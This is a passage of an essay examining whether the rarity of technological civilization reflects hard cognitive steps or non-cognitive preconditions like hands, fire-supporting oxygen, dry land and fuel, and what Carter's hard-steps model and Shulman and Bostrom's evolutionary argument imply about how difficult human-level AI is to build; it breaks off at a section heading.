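# Hands, fire, land, climate and fuel: rare preconditions of technology and what they imply about the difficulty of AI

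## The argument from evolution to AI, and what a hard step is

*Homo sapiens* is the only species in Earth's history to have built a technological civilization, meaning a society with metals, machines and large-scale energy use that could in principle build computers. Nobody knows how often such civilizations arise on planets with life. If they are rare, the rare part could be the mind, or it could be something else that technology needed, such as a hand that can grip, air in which wood burns, dry land, a steady climate, or coal near the surface. These other requirements are called non-cognitive preconditions of technology.

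The answer matters for artificial intelligence because several philosophers and computer scientists have treated evolution as evidence about how hard AI is to build. Their evolutionary argument is that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. A sceptic can reply that human intelligence arose by luck. But luck in the supply of coal differs from luck in the design of brains, because engineers who already have computers and electricity do not need coal to form again, but they do need a workable design for intelligence.

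### The argument, premise by premise

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, gave an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and squid are mollusks, and their large brains evolved separately from those of vertebrates. He described a filmed octopus that kept probing a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, retreated to its lair between attempts, and finally pulled out the cork. Moravec concluded that if a thing has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He also remarked in passing that only humans had developed a technological culture.

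The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He argued for the second by saying that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. He acknowledged that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck", but he thought it made at least a prima facie case.

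Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave the question of luck a premise of its own. Their main version, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
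4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

It follows that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long. Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and would grant premise 4. Premise 3 requires some optimism about engineers, which has to be justified from outside the argument. Too much optimism would make the argument pointless, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that evolution almost never solves. Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* makes a modest case for the premise, arguing that what evolution achieved puts an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem, and that people search with theory and planning while evolution relies on small random changes. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission,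 all relatively hard for evolution.

A second version replaces premises 3 and 4 with a claim about computing power. Engineers would rerun evolution by breeding programs on computers fast enough to match the work of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to do this by brute force. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive in the world at any time, and that a billion years of evolution had to be simulated within one year. This would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. They thought more efficient search could cut the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but could not say how many.

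Both versions depend on premise 2, which fails if human intelligence was a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the other, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so scattered that evolution finds one on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If Hard Intelligence is true, the fact that evolution produced human intelligence gives engineers almost no encouragement.

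However, premise 2 is about intelligence, not civilization. If minds like ours arose on most planets with animals, but hardly any of those planets had usable fuel, technological civilizations would be very rare and premise 2 would still be true.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence of ease

The evolution of intelligence on Earth does not support premise 2, because intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that happens on nearly every planet with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to observe them. Shulman's talk contrasts intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is a reason to think it is not so hard.

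The astrophysicist Brandon Carter had earlier explained the logic with an example in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the culprits are either mostly mice or almost entirely rats. Someone sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to take a rat, it would probably have caught a mouse under either theory (unless mice were very rare), so the catch leaves the odds unchanged. Evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory. We are in a similar position, because we could only find ourselves on a planet that has observers.

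Philosophers disagree about the correct rules for reasoning from one's own existence, and one of the leading rules favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. But after reading Shulman and Bostrom, Chalmers took the problem seriously enough that *The Singularity: A Reply* gives the evolutionary argument only a "secondary role", behind an argument from the possibility of simulating a brain.

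Moravec's octopus is better evidence about how easily intelligence evolves than human existence is. Human observers had to have intelligent ancestors, but they did not have to share a planet with intelligent mollusks. When the same innovation appears independently in separate lineages, that is evidence that it is not wildly improbable. But this evidence covers only the level of intelligence that octopuses and crows reached, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that those animals and humans all inherited a primitive nervous system from one common ancestor. The independent origins therefore don't show whether that nervous system evolved by luck.

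### Carter's argument from our late arrival

The timing of evolution offers another kind of evidence. Carter compared the time that evolution on Earth had taken, about 4 billion years, with the time available, about 10 billion years, for which he used the Sun's lifetime as a steadily burning star. He compared both with a third, unknown length of time, which is the average time that a planet like ours would need to produce a "scientific civilization" if nothing cut the process short.

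Carter compared this unknown average with the time available. If the average were much shorter, civilizations should usually appear early in their star's life, and he could think of no particular reason why ours should have been so delayed. He thought it unlikely in advance that the two would be about the same, because the pace of evolution and the burning of a star have nothing directly to do with each other. If the average were much longer, nearly every planet would run out of time, and the few that produced observers would be ones where evolution went unusually fast. Finishing very early would be rarer still, so the observers should typically find that a good part of their star's life has already passed. We do find that, and Carter inferred that civilizations like ours are improbable on any given planet, even a favourable one.

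He then built a simple mathematical model. Reaching civilization requires a number of steps. Many are easy, in the sense that they will almost certainly happen in the time available, and Carter left them out. What remains are the hard steps (he called them "critical"). A hard step is a necessary step whose expected waiting time is longer than the time available, so that most planets never complete it. Carter gave each hard step the same constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, which makes its average waiting time 1/λ. The chance that one such step has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If there are n of them and they are independent, the chance that all have happened is

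p = (1 − e^(−λt))ⁿ.

When the steps are hard, λt is small and the expression in brackets is very nearly λt. The chance of finishing by time t is therefore close to (λt)ⁿ, which grows as t to the power n. Suppose each step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet has 10 billion years available. About one planet in ten succeeds if there is one hard step, and about one in a thousand if there are three. Doubling the available time would double the number of successes in the first case and multiply it by eight in the second.

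The same power law determines when the successful planets finish. With one hard step, half of them finish in the first half of the available time. With two, a quarter do, with three, an eighth, and with ten, about one in a thousand. The more hard steps there are, the closer to the deadline a successful planet should finish. Since the Sun seemed to be only about halfway through its life, Carter concluded that there had probably been one or two hard steps, which surprised him because he had expected a large number. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates.

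Later estimates put the deadline well before the Sun burns out. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models in which rising temperatures or a shortage of carbon dioxide will end the biosphere, or at least its land plants, in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. On these estimates, humans arrived about 70 to 80 percent of the way through the available time, so the record can fit more hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, 21 percent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. About 0.8 of the available time had passed, and 0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21. This makes seven hard steps possible, though a somewhat strained fit, and rules out hundreds.

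### Five locks in one hour

Hanson found in 1998 that the dates do not show which steps were the hardest, even if they are evidence of how many hard steps there were. He illustrated this with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials of ten digits each, so they take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, you could guess fairly well from the record of a single run which time belonged to which lock.

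Now suppose that everyone who tries gets only one hour for all five locks, and that you hear only about the people who open them all in time. In Hanson's example of a successful attempt, the locks took about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still took much less time than the others, but the other three took similar times, although one of them is a hundred times harder than another.

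This is because an hour is very short for a lock that usually takes a hundred. Its chance of opening is practically the same in every minute, so if it opens within the hour, it is about as likely to open early as late. The same is nearly true of the ten-hour lock. All the locks must also open within the same hour, so runs in which one lock took most of it have usually failed and are not counted. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result. If T is the total time available and E is the average time the easy steps take, then each of n hard steps takes (T − E)/(n + 1) on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. Treating the three difficult locks as hard steps gives (1 − 0.11)/4 hours, or about 13 minutes each.

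Making a hard lock even harder reduces the number of people who succeed but doesn't change the pattern of times among those who do. If the hundred-hour lock took a hundred thousand hours instead, a thousandth as many people would succeed. According to *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the statistician David Aldous later extended the result to histories that branch along many possible paths.

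So for planets, we cannot tell from the fossil record whether a given hard step happens on one planet in a hundred or one in a trillion, or what sort of step it was. Carter was timing the arrival of a scientific civilization, which needed a capable brain and all the other preconditions of technology. His model would fit the dates equally well if the last hard step had been the evolution of a suitable hand.

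The model limits how many hard steps are likely to fall within a short period. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. If five hard steps fell at random over the past 4.4 billion years, with the last right at the end, the chance that any of the other four fell within the final 6 million years is roughly half a percent. The growth of the human brain, the control of fire and the beginning of farming all happened in that period, so at most one of them is likely to have been a hard step of the kind Carter modelled.

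### Repeatable steps, try-once conditions and environmental windows

Carter's model does not fit every precondition of technology. It covers repeatable hard steps, which have a small, constant chance of happening at any time (Hanson and colleagues call them "try-try" steps). The origin of the genetic code is a plausible example. On a young planet with the right chemistry, reactions occur in countless places at once, and failure one year does not reduce the chance of success the next.

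A step of this kind can require several developments together. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach all at once, where the range of available designs for each part grows steadily over time. Four such parts would raise the exponent n by four, just as four separate hard steps would.

Other requirements are try-once conditions, which are either met from the start or never met, however much time passes. The share of a planet's surface that is dry land is one, at least to the extent that the planet's original water supply determines it. Hanson and colleagues show that such conditions add nothing to the exponent n. If only one planet in a million had enough land, civilizations would be a million times rarer, but the successful ones would arise no later in the lives of their planets. Timing evidence like Carter's therefore puts no limit on how many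 try-once conditions there were or how improbable they were. This matters here because several of the non-cognitive candidates may be try-once conditions.

Other steps are impossible for a long time and then become possible. Oxygen-breathing life could not evolve until the atmosphere held enough oxygen, which microbes had to produce over hundreds of millions of years. Once conditions allow such a step, an environmental window is open, and the step may follow without much luck. Mills and colleagues propose that the whole history of human origins was a series of these windows opening, with no hard steps at all. This challenges Carter's argument. He rejected a short expected time because he could think of no reason for a long delay, but the slow chemistry of the Earth's surface is such a reason. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*,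 examine another possible reason, frequent catastrophes that undid earlier progress.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They acknowledge that the five most popular candidates for hard steps (the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*) are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, much as the lock example suggests. This is some support for hard steps, but less than it seems, because researchers had already proposed even spacing as a test for choosing candidates.

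Geologists can sometimes date when conditions first allowed a step, which gives a more direct check on how hard it was. A step that followed soon after was probably not very hard, however late it came in the planet's history. If a billion years passed before it happened, a repeatable hard step becomes the more natural explanation.

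## How to decide whether a proposed step matters for AI

The example of coal showed that a step can be very improbable and still have no bearing on AI. So we should ask what a step was for before asking how hard it was.

### What each step was for

Some steps mattered only to technology. Access to metal ores is one such *technology-only* step, because people without ores can think as well as people with them but cannot build a steam engine.

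*Supporting* steps, such as breathing oxygen, helped intelligence to evolve but are not part of how a mind works. They supplied the energy that a large brain uses, or put animals in situations where the clever ones left more offspring. The non-cognitive preconditions of technology are all either technology-only or supporting.

The rest are *cognitive* steps, which are part of how the mind itself works or learns. Examples are the nerve cell and whatever change in the brain allowed our ancestors to use language.

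In doubtful cases, it helps to imagine taking the thing away from a person alive today. She would think as well as before without coal, and also without cooked food if she got enough calories some other way. But if her nerve cells stopped changing with experience, she could no longer learn. The same question applies to a child, and hands are hard to classify because a mind may need something while it develops that it can later do without.

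Engineers don't have to repeat the technology-only steps because they already live in a technological civilization. They can skip the supporting steps because they have substitutes. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that power living cells, although much of the evolutionary search may have gone into those molecules. Engineers can also reward intelligence directly, for example by giving a machine a series of gradually harder tests. In nature, intelligence is favored only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gets little use from learning.

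Engineers have no such ready substitute for a cognitive step. A computer with plenty of power and the right rewards still needs a design that can learn and reason. That design need not copy the brain's, so engineers may be able to skip a particular cognitive step. But if workable designs of any kind are extremely scarce, engineers face that scarcity too.

Shulman and Bostrom make a similar distinction. They think background conditions, such as the Earth's geology and a lack of meteor impacts, are relatively unlikely to correspond to serious problems for AI designers. They find it somewhat less implausible that early nerve cells contain something very difficult to design. Computer models of single neurons predict the behavior of real ones well, but could still be missing something subtle.

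The sorting also shows that premise 2 of their argument, that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, is stronger than the argument requires. If a supporting step were extremely improbable, human intelligence would hardly ever evolve, and the premise would be false. But the engineers' task would be no harder, because they skip that step. The evolutionary argument requires only that evolution finds a workable design for intelligence fairly readily once animals have the energy and the incentive for it.

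### Sorting the published lists

The cerebral breakthrough, one of Carter's two original candidates, is plainly a cognitive step. The other, the origin of the genetic code, looks like a supporting step, since it gave natural selection something to work on. This second classification is open to some disagreement. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that the organisation of the genome is a valuable representation for evolutionary search. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) groups the genetic code with symbolic language as an "algorithmic" bottleneck. But even if the genetic code was an algorithmic achievement, engineers do not have to repeat it, because they already have reliable digital codes for storing and copying designs.

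Carter (2007) expanded the list to six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, responding to the shorter estimates of the Earth's remaining habitable time. The six are life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and ourselves. Carter describes the last step in one place as the emergence of "very large brained animals" and in another as the emergence of our civilization. The difference hardly matters for counting the steps, which was his purpose, but it matters a great deal for AI, because a large brain is a cognitive step and much of what turned large-brained animals into a civilization was not cognitive.

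The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten steps in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, which Mills and colleagues condense to nine. The nine are the origin of life, the fermentation of sugar, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, oxygen respiration, complex cells, a precursor of the eye, the chordates (the group that includes all vertebrates), the internal skeleton and *Homo sapiens*. Barrow and Tipler held that every hard step must be essential to an intelligent species. The octopus has a large brain but no backbone or bones, which makes it doubtful that the chordates and the internal skeleton meet this condition.

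In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why we see no sign of civilizations spreading through space. He reasoned that at least one step between dead matter and such a civilization must be very improbable, and he listed nine candidates: the right star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, "tool-using animals with big brains", "where we are now", and colonization of the universe.

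In the seventh of these, we have to separate the big brain, which is a cognitive step, from the means of using tools, which may be technology-only. Hanson suggested that the last hard step could have been a coincidence of "large brains and good hands" in one animal. If so, big brains need not be rare. "Where we are now" is also too broad, as it covers everything from stone tools to spacecraft, including farming, metals and fuel. An online post, *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, uses a more helpful division, with one step from dolphin to human intelligence and another from human intelligence to technological civilization. It guesses that the most improbable step came before both, and before the first central nervous system.

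Mills and colleagues surveyed eight published lists of candidate steps, including Carter's two lists and Barrow and Tipler's. Only the origin of life and *Homo sapiens* appear on all eight. But to make the lists comparable, they grouped "human intelligence", "civilization" and Carter's cerebral breakthrough under *Homo sapiens*, so we cannot tell from the agreement on this entry whether the hard part was thinking or building.

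The biologist E. O. Wilson came closest to a list of non-cognitive preconditions. In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), he explained the uniqueness of humans by the "extreme improbability" of the adaptations that had to come first. The anthropologist Cadell Last sets out four of them in Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*:

- Life on land, because technology beyond simple stone tools requires fire.
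- A large body, because a small one cannot carry a human-sized brain. Wilson thought this was one reason why leafcutter ants, which farm and live in ventilated cities, have made no significant advance in 20 million years.
- Grasping hands, for manipulating the environment.
- Meat and the control of fire. Meat supplied more energy per gram than plants and rewarded cooperation, and fire helped with hunting and gave people a shared place to cook.

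Last agrees about body size and the need for some grasping limb, though he thinks a tentacle might do. He is less sure about land, meat and fire, because we have only one technological species to generalise from. None of Wilson's four preconditions is clearly cognitive, however, and that matters more for AI than these doubts. If Wilson was right about which steps were unlikely, the rarity of creatures like us is weak evidence that minds are hard to design.

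The table applies the sorting to all of these lists.

| Proposed step | Who lists it | What it provided | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right star system | Hanson | Energy and a habitable planet | Supporting |
| Origin of life, genetic code | Nearly everyone | Something for selection to work on | Supporting |
| Fermentation, photosynthesis, respiration | Barrow and Tipler; in part Carter | Energy | Supporting |
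| Complex cells, sex, many-celled animals | Carter; Hanson | Larger bodies, faster evolution | Supporting |
| Eye precursor | Barrow and Tipler | Information worth processing | Supporting, perhaps partly cognitive |
| Chordates, internal skeleton | Barrow and Tipler | Large, mobile bodies with a nerve cord | Supporting, perhaps partly cognitive |
| Large body | Wilson | Room for a large brain | Supporting |
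| Meat and fire | Wilson | Food energy and cooperation; later, metalworking | Supporting for food, technology-only for metal |
| Life on land | Wilson | Fire | Same as fire |
| Grasping hands | Wilson; half of Hanson's seventh step | Tools | Technology-only, unless hands shaped the mind |
| Big brain, "cerebral breakthrough" | Carter; half of Hanson's seventh step | Human-level reasoning | Cognitive |
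| Civilization | Carter; "where we are now" in Hanson | Metals, machines, computers | Technology-only |

Most of the entries are supporting steps. The only clearly cognitive one comes near the end, and several authors combine it with technology. Shulman and Bostrom consider the nervous system a plausible place for hidden difficulty, but it has no row of its own in Mills and colleagues' table either.

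### Was the step hard at all?

Once we know what a step was for, we can ask how improbable it was. Researchers have used three main kinds of evidence: how often the step happened independently, whether other lineages came close, and when it happened.

Barrow and Tipler counted a step as hard only if it had happened just once in the history of life. Eyes don't qualify, because they have evolved perhaps 40 times. Barrow and Tipler also wanted a hard step to depend on many genes, since they thought such a trait would leave traces in a lineage that later lost it.

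The number of times an innovation arose independently is evidence of how hard it is. Suppose an innovation is so hard that it would arise only 0.01 times on an average planet in the time available. Of the planets where it arises at all, it would arise more than once on about one in 200. If it is instead easy enough to arise five times on average, it would arise exactly once on only about 3 percent of the planets that have it. Among planets that have the innovation, a single origin is therefore about 30 times as likely if it is hard, and more than one origin is nearly 200 times as likely if it is easy. These figures assume that separate origins do not interfere with each other and that all of them leave evidence.

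A trait that evolved several times can still depend on one lucky step in a common ancestor, as with the nervous system that octopuses and humans both inherited. Eyes evolved many times, but in all animal lineages they use opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had. The many origins of the eye therefore do not show that opsins are easy to evolve.

When a step is known to have fully succeeded only once, near misses can help show how hard it was. Nobody has found another species with robustly human-level intelligence, but a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Mills and colleagues quote a comparative review that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. This makes it less likely that any single ingredient of human thought was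 a hard step. The combination could still have been hard, or the animals could be using methods that do not extend any further. Shulman and Bostrom compare the second possibility to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to other tasks.

The timing of a step is usually weak evidence by itself of how hard the step was. In Carter's model, six hard steps in 6 billion years would be about 0.86 billion years apart on average, but he notes that the random scatter in the dates is at least roughly as large as that gap. Timing is more useful when a trait has evolved independently in more than one lineage. Brains have grown fairly steadily relative to body size in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs went extinct 65 million years ago. Hanson inferred that if large brains required a hard step, it must have come at least 300 million years ago, before mammals and birds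 separated. Alternatively, he suggested, the last hard step could have been something that mammals had and birds lacked, such as a potential for language.

The timing test would miss one kind of cognitive luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that the first design to appear shuts out the rest, and that few of these early designs can be scaled up to human-level intelligence. Most planets would then reach a dead end, and the timeline on the few that did not would look ordinary. Engineers could conceivably hit similar dead ends, though they are better than evolution at abandoning an approach and trying another.

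### Why a single origin can mislead

Mills and colleagues accept that their five leading candidates appear to be unique, but argue that an easy step could appear unique too. They give two reasons why an easy step might seem to have happened only once, and another why it might have happened late.

An innovation may seem unique because the evidence of its other origins has disappeared. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, where the fossil record is poorest. He also found that, among groups with a fossil record that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently, between half and three quarters contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its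 own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly think that photosynthetic structures had been acquired from bacteria in this way only once.

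This explanation works best for ancient steps, such as the origin of complex cells, and less well for the human lineage, whose record is much younger. Mills and colleagues argue that the remains of an industrial civilization from hundreds of millions of years ago could be absent or hard to recognise, but that gives us no reason to think there was one.

Another possibility is that the first lineage to succeed prevented others from following. Living things have evolved ways of getting energy from light only twice, once using chlorophyll and once using a simpler pigment called retinal. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) modelled how much energy each system yields for the light it receives and the protein it requires. Chlorophyll does better in dim light and retinal in bright light, with the crossover at about 186 micromoles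 of photons per square metre per second. Together they leave no light level at which a crude new system could compete. The absence of a third origin is therefore not good evidence that such systems are hard to evolve. It doesn't show that they are easy either, since the model concerns competition after the first two had appeared.

Humans may have blocked other species in the same way. Mills and colleagues, like Shulman and Bostrom, point out that our ancestors may have driven their closest relatives to extinction, and that we now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. This might explain why no second technological species has appeared alongside us. But blocking can only start once the first technological species exists, so it cannot explain why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years when there were animals but no humans.

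That gap needs an explanation based on timing, and Mills and colleagues rely on environmental windows, chiefly the late rise of oxygen. If human-like animals were impossible until recently, there has been less time for a second origin. Hanson had already conceded a similar point. Because the first fossils of large complex cells coincide with a rise in oxygen, he concluded that a hard step probably did not happen then, though one could have happened earlier in populations too small to leave fossils.

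If an environmental window explains an innovation, we should also expect several lineages that were ready for the change to respond at about the same time once the barrier lifts. If only one did, defenders of the window explanation have to add that the others left no evidence or that the first one shut them out. An innovation that appeared in many places soon after conditions allowed it is therefore a much better case for a window than one that appeared once.

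Carter answered the oxygen argument by saying that living things made the oxygen. He argued that sex led to more varied life, which buried more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. If the evolution of sex was a hard step, the window opened late because that step came late. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the later rise in oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They allow that it may not have been, in which case there would be "geologic" hard steps even if there were no biological ones. They also leave room for try-once conditions such as the Earth's mass, composition and distance from the Sun.

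The outcome of this dispute matters very little for AI. Photosynthesis, sex, complex cells and oxygen are supporting steps on either view, and engineers skip them whether they are common or rare on other planets. Of the five leading candidates, only *Homo sapiens* contains a clearly cognitive step. For that step, Mills and colleagues rely mainly on the abilities of other animals and on the possibility of blocking. These are reasons to doubt that the step was hard, but they don't show that it was easy.

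Astronomers may eventually be able to test parts of the argument. The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, a popular account by Mills and his co-authors, proposes searching planets around other stars for signs of life, photosynthesis and intelligence. If many old, Earth-like planets had oxygen-rich air, that would count against several supposedly hard supporting steps. Finding no technology on those planets would be harder to interpret, because a planet with clever animals but no usable fuel would look much the same through a telescope as one with no clever animals.

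## Air that supports fire, and dry land

Even on a planet with forests and coal, fuel burns in the open only if the air contains enough oxygen, and for most of the Earth's history it contained too little. The astrophysicists Balbi and Frank (2023) argue that low oxygen could keep an intelligent species from ever developing advanced technology, because animals can live on much less oxygen than fires need.

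### How much oxygen a fire needs

Today's air is 21 percent oxygen. When experimenters tried to light paper in air with different amounts of oxygen, ignition was certain only above 20 percent and became much less likely below 18.5 percent. The lower limit for burning was around 16 percent. In other experiments, the amounts of carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide that burning material gave off varied widely once oxygen fell below 18 percent, which suggests that the material was reacting only with oxidizer it already contained and no longer with the air. Balbi and Frank therefore put the threshold for open-air fires at about 18 percent.

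Animals need less than that, and small ones need very little.

| Oxygen in the air | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Single complex cells and tiny many-celled organisms |
| 2% | Animals about 1 mm in size, with simple circulation |
| 11–12% | Permanent human settlement |
| 12% | Animals the size of the smallest mammals, about 3 cm |
| 16% | Paper burns, with difficulty |
| 18% | Fires keep burning in the open |
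| 20% | Paper reliably catches fire |

The figure for human settlement is converted from an estimate by Mills and colleagues, who worked from the highest places where people live permanently. The other figures come from Balbi and Frank. On a planet with between 12 and 18 percent oxygen, animals like us could breathe but could not light a fire.

These thresholds are harder to apply to planets with thinner or thicker air. At the highest human settlements, a breath contains a little over half as much oxygen as at sea level. Fires still burn there, because oxygen makes up the same 21 percent of the air. A planet with less nitrogen than the Earth could therefore have fires with less total oxygen than the Earth has.

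### Metals, and the alternatives to burning

Balbi and Frank use the radio telescope as their mark of advanced technology, and nobody can build one without metal. Copper melts at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C. Balbi and Frank give 750 to 900 °C for bronze, an alloy of copper and tin. People had copper tools and weapons by the sixth millennium BCE. From then until the early industrial era, metalworkers reached the temperatures they needed by burning wood or charcoal in air. Modern industry also needs heat to refine oil (about 370 °C) and to make nitrogen fertilizer (about 450 °C). An electric furnace could supply that heat today, but a society without metal has no practical way to generate the electricity.

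Fluorine, chlorine and nitrous oxide can also make fuel burn, as oxygen does. But fluorine and chlorine react with so many other things that neither could build up in a planet's air. According to Balbi and Frank, all three cause explosive reactions under Earth-like conditions, and these are difficult to control or keep going. Some materials, such as gunpowder, carry their own oxidizer, but someone has to make them first.

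Heat can also come from concentrated sunlight, volcanic ground or natural nuclear reactions. Balbi and Frank accept that a species could in principle use these sources, but they think burning plant matter is much easier because it works almost anywhere, keeps itself going and is portable. This is a good reason to treat fire as the normal route to metal, though it doesn't rule out the others. Concentrating enough sunlight to melt copper would take good mirrors or lenses, and the obvious materials for those, metal and glass, are made in furnaces.

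Balbi and Frank place the oxygen problem late in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. In their view, low oxygen reduces the fraction of intelligent species that develop interstellar communication, but not necessarily the fraction of planets where intelligence evolves. The oxygen that fires need beyond what people need to breathe is therefore required only for technology, unless cooking helped the human brain to grow.

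### When the air became good enough

Oxygen first became a lasting part of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when it rose to between 0.06 and 2 percent. A second rise, between about 750 and 520 million years ago, took it above 3 percent. Mills and colleagues estimate that it settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of Earth's history to date. They put the minimum for combustion at 87.8 percent of today's oxygen, or about 18.4 percent of the air. Their work gives a date for when the air became able to support fire, but it isn't an independent check on Balbi and Frank's threshold, since Frank is an author of both papers.

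One reconstruction of past oxygen levels suggests that fire may have become impossible again for a few tens of millions of years around 200 and 180 million years ago, when dinosaurs and early mammals were already living on land. If so, a tool-using species that evolved then could not have cast metal.

Oxygen may also tend to stay at levels where fires are possible. Some researchers think that above 25 percent oxygen, lightning would start so many fires that plant cover would shrink, and oxygen production with it. Others have found that moist vegetation could survive above 30 percent. If the first group is right, the present level is less of a coincidence than it looks, because oxygen can rise until fires start to hold plants back. Forested planets would then often have air that supports fire.

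On other planets, the window might never open. Mills and colleagues point out that if a planet started with a different composition, its rocks and gases might use up oxygen as fast as living things produced it. The starting composition would then be a try-once condition.

### The odds of coming from land

Fire also needs a dry place. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) asked how surprising it is that the only technological species we know of evolved on land, when most places with liquid water may have no land.

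They assumed that about one star in ten has a rocky planet at the right distance for surface water, and that about a tenth of those planets have both land and sea. This gives 0.01 worlds with land habitats per star. They put the number of ocean worlds at about 100 per star, almost all of them icy bodies with water beneath the ice, including many that drift between the stars. The ratio of land habitats to ocean habitats, r, is then about 1 in 10,000, provided that the same fraction of each is suitable for technological life.

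By Carter's formula, a habitat that lasts for a time T produces at least one technological species with probability 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the rate at which they arise. Lingam and colleagues gave land habitats 10 billion years and ocean habitats 1 billion. Call the resulting probabilities A for land and B for oceans. The chance that a technological species picked at random comes from land is

P = rA / (rA + B).

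If such species arise very easily, A and B are both close to 1, and P is about 1 in 10,000. If they arise with great difficulty, A is about ten times B because land habitats last ten times as long, and P rises to about 1 in 1,000. If they arise at a rate of one per 4 billion years, roughly what the Earth's history would suggest if we were typical, A is 0.92, B is 0.22 and P is about 1 in 2,400.

So either humans are a fluke or oceans are much worse than land at producing technological species. Lingam and colleagues offer three ways in which oceans could be worse:

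- Technological species arise in oceans at a rate at least 1,000 times lower than on land.
- Ocean habitats stay suitable for less than a ten-thousandth of the time that land habitats do, which would be about a million years.
- The fraction of ocean worlds that are suitable at all is 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the fraction of worlds with land.

The second explanation is doubtful, even according to the paper itself. On Saturn's moon Enceladus, the reactions between rock and water that could feed microbes may last about 100 million years, which is short for a habitat but a hundred times longer than this explanation allows. The third explanation is easier to believe, because buried oceans may lack oxygen or dissolved phosphorus, and in very deep ones a layer of high-pressure ice could seal the water off from the rock.

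The surprise comes almost entirely from those buried oceans. The paper's figures give only about 0.035 planets per star with a surface ocean and no land. If we count only these and give them as much time as land habitats, r is about 0.29 and the chance of a land origin is 22 percent, which needs no special explanation. The calculation is therefore strong evidence that ice-covered oceans rarely produce technology, if the paper's estimate of how common they are is right, but much weaker evidence about open seas.

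### Is it hard to think in water, or hard to build?

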